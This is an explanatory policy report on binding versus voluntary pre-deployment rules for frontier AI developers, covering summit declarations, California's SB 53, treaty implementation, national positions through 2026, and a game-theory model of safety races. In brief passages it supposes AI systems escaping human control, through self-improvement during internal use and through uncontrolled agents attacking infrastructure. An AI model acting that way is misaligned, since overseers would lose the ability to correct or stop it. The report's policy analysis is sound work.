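# Should international AI agreements bind frontier developers before deployment or rely on voluntary commitments?

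## Legal force, timing and who is bound

An international agreement on frontier AI is an understanding between governments about how companies may develop and release the most capable AI models. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Governments have discussed such agreements at four summits: Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the summits produced declarations and, at Seoul, voluntary promises by companies. More than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi text. Governments now disagree over whether a future agreement should impose legal duties on developers before they release a model or keep relying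 on promises.

Deployment, or release, means making a model available to users outside the developer. Internal use means running the model inside the developer's organisation, including in tests, before or without release. A pre-deployment rule is a duty the developer must meet before release, such as notifying an authority or testing the model.

The debate often merges three questions: whether the duty is binding or voluntary, whether it applies before or after release, and whether it falls on states or companies. Someone who objects to "binding rules" may be objecting only to a government permit before each release, which is one of many things a law could require.

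### Force and timing

A binding rule is a legal duty, and breaching it has legal consequences. A voluntary commitment is a published promise that no law requires and that does not by itself create a legal duty. Either can apply before or after an AI system is released.

The best-known voluntary promise about the period before release is the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024), which sixteen companies agreed to. Each company promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework saying which capabilities it regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. Voluntary promises can also cover released products.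 The commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later audited, included rewards for outsiders who report flaws and tools for recognising AI-generated content.

California's *SB 53* (2025) legally requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new frontier model. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, within 15 days of discovering it. A large developer that fails to do either faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

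Some arrangements fall between the categories. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House, promising internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. These commitments are firmer than the September ones, which had no dates, but they are still only promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

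SB 53 does something close to the reverse. A large developer writes its own safety framework and decides much of its content, including the thresholds and safeguards, but the law makes failure to follow the framework punishable. The developer may change the framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason.

A duty that begins at release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The EU's AI Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains, and excludes models used for research or prototyping before that point. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

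### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties place duties on states, so a treaty duty has to pass through national law to reach a company. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states first agree on what they will prohibit. Article VII then requires each state to pass penal legislation and to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory, which includes companies, from doing what the treaty forbids to states (*Article VII National Implementation Measures*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Finally, a national authority applies the law. According to a checklist for legislators from the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the convention, national law must make companies report to this authority the information that the state needs for its own declarations to the OPCW.

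An AI treaty that works through domestic law would oblige the United States to pass a law, and that law would bind companies such as OpenAI and Google. Much of the treaty's force can be lost in that step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI as framed in principles for domestic law to carry out. The convention applies directly to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, the text published by the Council of the EU requires each party to "address risks and impacts" and to declare how it intends to do so. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, according to the Council of Europe's treaty record. A party that chose another approach could have the same treaty duty but require less of its companies.

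Legal obligations are also harder to enforce against states than against companies. A prosecutor or regulator can act against a company that breaks a statute, but a great power that breaks a treaty usually faces other states' disapproval. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that reputation would be the main reason for such states to comply with limits on AI development. States can also often withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as Finke explains, a party may withdraw under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no terms for withdrawal, a party has a right to withdraw only if the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies one. Finke recommends an explicit withdrawal clause for extraordinary events, with four months' notice, reasoning that the fastest construction of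 a frontier data centre so far took about that long and that parties should have time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up.

States are also unlikely to restrain their own developers unless they can verify that other states are keeping to the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that verification could be crucial both to making an agreement and to keeping it, because one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage. States could also agree to mutual recognition, under which one state accepts another's test or approval as its own. Developers would then not have to repeat the same test in every country, but each state would have to trust the others' testers.

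A company can sign a pledge at a summit without any of this. When the UK and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments and the companies that had signed them, no parliament had to act and no authority had to enforce anything. Such pledges can also reach developers whose governments have not joined an agreement. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed the company pledge, although China is not among the governments named in the leaders' declaration from the same summit, as reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The summit created no legal duties for companies or states. The leaders' declaration is soft law, the name for declarations, codes and principles that states agree to without legal obligation. So is the next day's ministerial statement, in which 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe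 risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

### The ladder of duties before release

Pre-deployment rules range from light to heavy. Any of the following could be the subject of a promise or of a law.

1. Publish. The developer must put certain information in public view by the time of release. SB 53's transparency report is of this kind. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played, but no official has to read the report before the model goes out.

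2. Notify. The developer must tell an authority that a model exists or is coming. In the EU's AI Act, under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets a set condition, or once it becomes known that it will. Such a condition is a trigger: the fact that brings a duty into play. A trigger may be an amount of computing power, a measured capability or a planned release. SB 53 uses computing power, and counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

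3. Give access for testing. The developer must let outsiders carry out a pre-deployment evaluation, which is testing of a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. (Developers also run such evaluations themselves.) Four companies agreed to give access at the Bletchley summit. In April 2024, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* recounts, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute what they had agreed. SB 53 does not treat handing a model to an evaluator as deployment, so testing of this kind does not itself set off the duties that attach to release.

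4. Wait. The developer must hold the model back for a fixed period, so that an authority has time to examine it and object. US merger law works in this way: companies planning a large merger file a notice and may complete the deal when the period ends, unless the government acts to stop them.

5. Obtain permission. This is licensing, a rule under which a developer may not release a model until an authority gives permission.

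The top two rungs can be combined. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, propose requiring a government licence for every frontier model, based on an audit by an approved independent body. Audits would be "deemed approved after a set time", as in merger review, so a slow regulator would not hold up a release as it would under a licence that requires explicit approval. Much of the argument about delay therefore depends on what happens if the regulator does not respond, which the word "licensing" does not specify.

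A binding agreement need not require licensing; a treaty could oblige states only to require publication. SB 53 is a binding law of this least demanding kind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) observed that the statute covers reporting rather than authority over deployment, and that no institution could compel a frontier developer to delay or withdraw a release. The second observation was soon out of date. By July, Beier and MacCarthy were criticising the US administration for using export controls as a "kill switch" in a case involving the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. The Seoul commitments take the weakest legal form, but they include a promise not to release a model at all if its risks stay too high, which is one of the strongest made anywhere on the subject.

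### The two positions and what they depend on

One argument for binding rules before release is that some harm cannot be reversed. A company can switch off a service it hosts, but it cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded or undo an attack carried out with a model's help. Penalties after the event come too late to prevent such harm. Competition also weakens voluntary commitments, because a company that keeps a restrictive promise falls behind one that does not. As Fauchet (2026) writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them", an argument he applies to countries as well as companies. A common legal duty would remove this disadvantage. It would also stop developers from defining the scope of their own oversight, a freedom that Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects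 to in the White House accord. Some developers also want shared limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Fauchet responds that an agreement among a handful of companies will fail unless it becomes global.

The case for voluntary commitments starts from uncertainty about which rules would work. A law written now would fix today's guesses about thresholds and tests, and legislatures are slow to correct mistakes. Even Fauchet expects any standard to need revisiting within a year or two. Voluntary commitments let companies try different methods and let governments see which succeed before making any compulsory. Wang and colleagues, who also list the weaknesses of voluntary measures, grant that such measures let companies aim at something other than minimising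 legal risk and can align practice across countries with different legal systems. Voluntary commitments are also available immediately, whereas Beier and MacCarthy, who want binding law, concede that international agreements seem years away. A mistaken approval rule could also do great damage by delaying medicines and scientific results or by giving the lead to countries outside the agreement. US Vice President JD Vance made the economic version of this argument in Paris in 2025. On this view, the White House accord is a sensible beginning. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" but finds that it leaves other questions open.

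Much of this disagreement is about facts. Each position needs certain things to be true, and different kinds of evidence bear on them.

| Factual question | The case for binding rules needs | The case for voluntary commitments needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies keep voluntary promises? | Often not, above all when keeping them is costly | Well enough, or better as practice matures | Audits that compare promises with conduct |
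| Does caution cost a developer its position? | Yes, so that each waits for the others | Not much, because customers and investors reward safety | Formal models of races; conduct in 2026 |
| Do tests before release find danger? | Yes, for any rule that relies on testing | Not reliably enough to justify holding a model back | Experiments on evaluations |
| Does serious harm follow release, and is it hard to undo? | Yes | Rarely, or developers can repair it in time | Cases from 2026 |
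| Do approval rules slow innovation? | Little, or by less than the harm they prevent is worth | A great deal | The record of other industries |
| Do treaties change what states do? | Yes, and more than soft law does | No more than pledges do | The record of earlier treaties; formal models |

These questions matter more for some options than for others. If tests before release miss most dangers, the case for licensing is much weaker, because a licence is little more reliable than the test behind it. The case for voluntary safety frameworks is also weaker, because they commit a company to acting on the results of its own tests. The case for a duty to notify is almost unaffected. Evidence that approval slows innovation weakens the case for waiting periods and permits but has little bearing on publication.

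Each source of evidence has its own weakness. Audits of voluntary commitments can usually cover only what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues scored a company zero on an item when they found no adequate public documentation, so a low score may mean the company disclosed little, not that it broke a promise. States tend to sign treaties that require what they already meant to do, which makes a treaty look effective even where it changed nothing. Drug approval and aircraft certification offer decades of data, but drugs and aircraft change far more slowly than AI models do.

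## Positions taken in international forums

Since February 2025, governments have argued over frontier AI at two AI summits, a G7 meeting, several UN sessions and a conference in Shanghai. Most of the texts they signed contain few substantive commitments, so their speeches usually show more clearly where they disagree.

### Paris, February 2025

The Trump administration argued against heavy AI regulation at the Paris AI Action Summit, a few weeks after taking office. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit* quoted his warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also hoped for a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's discussions.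 Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reported that he objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said that America would not accept it.

A lot depends on the word "excessive". Vance's warning has more force against waiting periods and licences than against a duty to notify.

Fifty-eight states, including China, India, France and Japan, joined the EU and the African Union Commission in signing the summit's closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full. Their priorities included wider access to AI, sustainable growth and cooperation on governance. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that resulted. They placed no duty on developers before or after release.

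The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes their reasons as very different. The Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. The British government named the same two subjects in a short statement quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Nobody had proposed a binding rule, so neither country was voting against one.

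President Emmanuel Macron of France responded to Vance in a closing speech after Vance had left. Macron also favoured cutting red tape, DW reported, but argued that trustworthy AI needed regulation.

### The United Nations, September 2025

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council's debate on AI on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). According to the UN's automatic transcript, he argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes governments more likely to use AI for tyranny (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he thought were holding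 the technology back.

CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* connects this position to an export policy meant to make American AI the world's standard and to doubt that AI poses risks large enough to need global rules. The doubt about risk matters more for the question of timing. A government that expects no catastrophe has little reason to require checks before release, since it expects to be able to correct mistakes afterwards.

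The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes Kratsios as rejecting all international oversight. His statement was somewhat narrower. Mutual recognition of national tests, for example, would not give any international body control, and it is unclear whether he would call it global governance.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as cases where countries had agreed on rules and built institutions for a dangerous technology. He asked for a legally binding instrument by 2026, but only on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, not on the release of frontier models.

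China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the UN and said that AI must stay under human control. He wanted governance frameworks and standards to be based on "broad consensus", which in practice gives every large country a veto. He also criticised "high fences around a small yard", a phrase for American restrictions on technology exports, so China was asking for access to technology as well as for rules. Ma did not propose any conditions that developers would have to meet before releasing a model.

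Several developing countries asked for more than China did. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework covering both the development and deployment of AI, with independent audits, and said private development could not continue to escape public scrutiny. Sierra Leone wanted global norms that would hold both companies and states accountable for deploying systems with foreseeable risks to peace. Pakistan warned that AI could become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly and wanted the UN to be central to AI governance.

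Two African ministers gave reasons that differ from the usual case for rules before release. Sierra Leone's minister argued that a global framework was necessary because a few countries and companies hold so much power over everyone else. Algeria's minister pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's population but about 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and said the continent refused to become a "lab rat" for AI. Compulsory testing of American and Chinese models might protect Africans from an unsafe release, but it would not bring data centres to the continent.

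Russia and Britain did not fit a simple division between regulators and the United States. Russia's representative said that a race to develop AI could threaten humanity's future, but questioned whether the Security Council was a suitable place to discuss it, given its mandate and the number of Western states on it. David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said that the only way forward was "resilience", which he explained as learning to use AI tools and embedding them safely in society. He spoke about Britain's AI Security Institute and its support for scientific reports, but did not ask for a treaty.

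Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Council that verifying any agreement would require new technology. Earlier that week he had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), whose lead organisers were Niki Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including former politicians, 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu, signed as an organisation.

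The call's signatories want governments to build on companies' existing voluntary commitments and enforce them, so that every advanced developer is held to the same thresholds. A company that made its Seoul commitments sincerely should have little objection in principle, though it might object to a government deciding when it had crossed a threshold.

Red lines are prohibitions, but some would need a pre-deployment rule to work. One of the campaign's examples is a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack critical infrastructure, which would require someone to test agents for that ability before release. Another would explicitly require developers of AI for children to carry out a child-rights impact assessment before deployment. The organisers say they do not endorse any particular red line and that scientists and diplomats should define them. This must have made it easier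 to collect signatures, but it leaves the most difficult work, defining the red lines, undone.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Five months later, the American wording was blunter. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) dropped the reference to centralised control by international bodies and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up an atmosphere of fear, and told other governments that joining international efforts would be either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination.

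Kratsios gave a fuller argument than Vance had. He said governance should be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought fear had held back for decades. He also argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies from competitors and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

The point about established companies is a serious one, because a large developer can spread the cost of tests and lawyers over far more revenue than a small one can. It matters less when a rule applies only above a very high level of computing power, as California's does, because such a rule mostly affects companies that are already large. The argument about developing countries is harder to reconcile with what their ministers had said at the Security Council. Panama and Sierra Leone had themselves asked for international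 rules, partly to limit the power of the companies whose products Kratsios was offering.

Kratsios announced new financing for developing countries that import American AI, a program to include their companies in American technology exports, and a volunteer corps to help with deployment. The United States was competing with China for these governments' support by offering them AI capacity.

Kratsios accepted some regulation. He said that frameworks to protect the public were necessary to earn people's trust, which was close to Macron's argument in Paris. He wanted a national framework for the United States covering children, censorship, intellectual property and workers, with rules for each sector and type of use. This approach regulates what people do with AI. Supporters of rules for frontier developers want to regulate the model itself, because a model that can help with many kinds of attack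 may not belong to any sector until someone uses it.

Kratsios rejected global governance, but the United States endorsed the summit's text, after refusing to sign the one in Paris a year earlier. The US government evidently did not consider a non-binding statement to be a form of governance.

### The G7 at Évian, June 2026

France invited the heads of leading AI companies to lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian on 17 June 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States in close cooperation with other democracies. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do, according to an OpenAI briefing quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted cooperation against cyberattacks and bioterrorism,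 structured access to frontier models, and trade in chips that excluded China.

Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that G20 leaders set up after the financial crisis and that he used to chair. The article relied on an OpenAI official's account of a closed meeting. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also told reporters that countries and companies in the room had been "coalescing" around a forum for democratic countries, though OpenAI wants a forum and so has an interest in describing it as popular. The Next Web, which also drew on other accounts, reported that the meeting had produced no binding commitments and had been more of a conversation than a negotiation.

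Lehane said he hoped standards would help secure continued access to frontier models. Access had become a more pressing concern for other governments on 12 June, when the US government, citing national security, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models worldwide to comply. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. As Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the order expressly disclaims any licensing or permit requirement. The administration was thus promising developers that they would not need permission while using a different legal power to take a model away from its users. A licence with published criteria might be easier for developers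 to plan around.

Tom Wheeler, who criticized the White House accord later that year, responded to the executives in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026). He thought their proposal was self-serving but useful. Companies want common standards because complying with differing national rules is expensive, which he considered a legitimate concern. He wanted governments to accept the proposal only if they and civil society helped write the standards and someone enforced them, because without enforcement the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

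Wheeler pointed to international finance, where formally voluntary standards have had real force. National regulators apply the Basel III rules on bank capital, and the Financial Action Task Force blacklists countries that fall short of its standards on money laundering. A standard can therefore bind companies without a binding treaty, as long as national authorities adopt it or companies that ignore it suffer in the market. But Wheeler most wanted standards for commercial behaviour, including fair access to computing power, interconnection for application developers, and audits of companies' market conduct. Enforcing such standards could still leave companies free to release a dangerous model.

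Even if enforced, the companies' proposal for a club of democracies would not cover Chinese developers, and Amodei's plan would deliberately keep China out of the chip trade. The agreement could stop members from undercutting each other, but they would be relying on a technological lead to protect them from developers outside it.

The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers. The leaders were more definite on children's safety, committing to safety by design, AI systems suited to a user's age, and a harmonised framework to replace isolated national rules.

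### Geneva and Shanghai, July 2026

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 sent delegations. More than 60 ministers attended. The United States, which had denounced the forum in February, took part at working level. Its delegate, Katie Strickland, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

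The organisers had spent six months gathering views beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is the broadest comparison of priorities that any of these forums has produced, but respondents were self-selected, and those already worried about AI were probably more likely to write in. The rankings also do not show whether respondents who put safety first wanted compulsory tests before release, or whether governments that put capacity-building first would have opposed them.

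The governments' answer is fairly easy to explain, because most of the delegations in Geneva came from countries with no frontier developer to regulate. A rule on release would place little burden on those governments, but it would also provide little of what they lack. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which presented its first report at the session, estimated that the United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15%. The co-chairs' conclusions also support this explanation. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw emerging agreement that countries need to build capacity as well as gain access to AI, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who can develop and govern it.

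The panel wrote in its report that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it, an argument that favours acting early. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its work.

Speaking for the EU, the Commission's Roberto Viola called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU had just postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, which shows that a legislature committed to binding rules can find them hard to apply on schedule. The duties on developers of general-purpose models are separate, so the delay does not mean that Europe had given up on regulating frontier AI.

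Later in July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. That role falls well short of inspecting frontier models, but a standing organisation could take on new tasks later, and China would have a strong say in choosing them.

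China was supporting a central role for the UN while building an institution of its own, and the United States was also gathering partners. At a Washington summit in June on Pax Silica, the US initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach. Ten new partners joined the initiative, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Panama. Nine months earlier, Panama had asked the Security Council for an international regulatory framework. A small country may see no contradiction in wanting both secure supplies of American technology and international limits on it, and in asking for each where it has the best chance of getting it.

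### From the September calls to the Manchester Compact

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments connected to a proposed slowdown of AI development. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) presents experts' assessments of the proposed slowdown. Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the executives' warnings made international legal work on AI urgent.

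The risk of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). A year earlier, Kratsios had dismissed this kind of risk before the Security Council. The two positions are compatible if Washington objects mainly to international bodies, since a deal between two presidents involves none. Trump had acknowledged some dangers of AI but called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX", according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

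On 22 September the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Scientists and campaigners had been asking for binding limits for some time. At the end of the month, executives of the leading American companies instead signed a White House accord to "self-police" (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

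British policy had moved as well. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, said in September that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China allowed it to act as an "honest broker" in a worldwide agreement. On 30 November he proposed a Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

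- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

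Burnham's main reason was that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. If that happens, the danger could arise during internal use, before any duty tied to release applies. The first guardrail, as Burnham phrased it, is not tied to release.

None of the four specifies whether the duty is legal or voluntary, or when it begins. For example, a developer could satisfy the third by inviting an institute to examine a model after release, or a state could satisfy it by making independent tests a condition of release. Vague wording may help Britain persuade the United States to join, but whoever writes the standards will then have to make the hard choices. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

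At home, Burnham has so far asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. In the same announcement, he promised a law requiring essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours or face fines. Under that plan, a hospital would have a legal duty to report a serious attack carried out with AI, while the prime minister has only asked the model's developer to be open about incidents.

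The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set the end of 2026 as its deadline for an agreement. In late November, the UN secretary-general urged countries to put AI safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), and Britain was planning negotiations for 2027. The campaign's deadline will almost certainly pass without a deal.

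### Where a bargain might lie

Testing is the most likely area of agreement. Altman asked for common testing standards, the 21 leaders want compulsory tests, and Burnham wants independent experts to check developers' work. The US government has agreements to evaluate models from five companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, before release. In Geneva, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. The parties disagree about who should run the tests, whether a developer may decline them, and what should happen when a model does badly. States could begin by agreeing on shared testing methods, which would not commit anyone to blocking a release, and leave the consequences of poor results to national law.

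Protection of children may be a better precedent for pre-release rules than any government statement on catastrophic risk. G7 leaders committed to safety by design, which begins before a product is released. Kratsios put children first in his list of what an American framework should protect. A duty to assess AI products for children before release would be a much smaller requirement than a licence for frontier models, but it would establish that some checks must come before release.

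Agreeing on an institution looks harder than agreeing on the content. American officials reject control by international bodies, China and many developing countries want the UN at the centre, the companies proposed an American-led club, and Britain is offering the G20. The choice affects enforcement as well as prestige, because a country is unlikely to give sensitive information about its models to a body that its rival runs.

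Speeches are weak evidence of what any of these governments would accept in a negotiation. Ministers can call for mandatory testing in general terms without saying which models it would cover or what would happen to a domestic company that failed. Those who reject global governance may be stating a principle or taking a tough opening position. China complains about technology restrictions and says that AI must stay under human control. Its speeches are consistent with accepting inspections in return for chips, but also with refusing inspections whatever is offered.

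Positions have also shifted quickly. Britain refused to sign a mild statement in Paris, but less than two years later it was proposing a global compact. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may be politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. If so, current refusals don't reliably predict what governments would sign after a disaster, and the details officials work out beforehand could matter a great deal, because there would be little time to draft new ones.

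## What models of races and treaties predict

Vance and Kratsios warned that regulation would hold back a useful technology, while supporters of binding rules say that competition leads developers to break voluntary commitments. Both are claims about incentives. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show whether such claims follow from their assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true.

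### A race between two developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known formal argument for voluntary commitments. In its model, two developers race towards a breakthrough and choose between safe and unsafe work. Safe work costs c per round, while unsafe work avoids that cost and is s times as fast. Each round, the developers divide a market worth b in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a large prize B, which they split if they tie. Finishing takes about W rounds at the safe speed. An unsafe developer suffers a disaster with probability p_r, losing everything it has gained.

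The table gives a developer's average payoff per round if it sticks to one kind of work. The numbers use the values Han and colleagues chose (s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1, B = 10,000, W = 100) and a disaster probability of 0.5.

| This developer works | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safely | B/2W + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Unsafely | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) = 76.2 | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + b/2) = 38.5 |

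Two developers each get a payoff of 51 if both are careful and 38.5 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 76.2 and its rival gets almost nothing. Each developer therefore gets a higher payoff by cutting corners, whatever the other does. This is a prisoners' dilemma, so both cut corners and end up with 38.5.

Whether developers face a dilemma depends on p_r, the probability that unsafe work ends in disaster. The prize, B, is much larger than the other terms, so two safe developers each get about B/2W per round, and two unsafe ones each get about (1 − p_r)sB/2W. Here W is the number of rounds that safe development takes, and s is the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work. The pair does better with safe work when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is about 0.33 for s = 1.5.

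The other threshold concerns what developers will do. In Han and colleagues' model, developers tend to copy the more successful among them. In a large population, safe work spreads if it earns more on average than unsafe work against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires p_r above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78. Below 0.33, then, developers work unsafely and are jointly better off for it, and above 0.78 they work safely without outside pressure. There is a case for intervening only between these two values.

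With these payoffs, the middle zone also has two parts, divided at a p_r of about 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer gains nothing from unsafe work if its rival is safe, so each would be careful if it could count on the other. Credible reassurance might be enough there. Below 0.67, reassurance is useless, because a developer that trusts its rival to be careful has even more reason to cut corners.

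### Penalties and pledges

If the disaster probability is 0.15, two unsafe developers get about 65 each and two safe ones get 51 each, so a rule that forces both to work safely makes both worse off. In the simulations, a penalty slows the developer that receives it. When penalties were severe and placed little burden on whoever imposed them, safe development became dominant in much of the low-risk zone, which Han and colleagues count as over-regulation.

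A regulator could avoid this by penalising unsafe work only in the middle zone, but it would need to know the risk and the speed advantage beforehand. Han and colleagues connect this problem to a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980: people cannot predict a technology's effects until it is in use, and by then they may no longer be able to control it. Opponents of early AI rules can cite the difficulty of predicting effects, while supporters can cite the loss of control.

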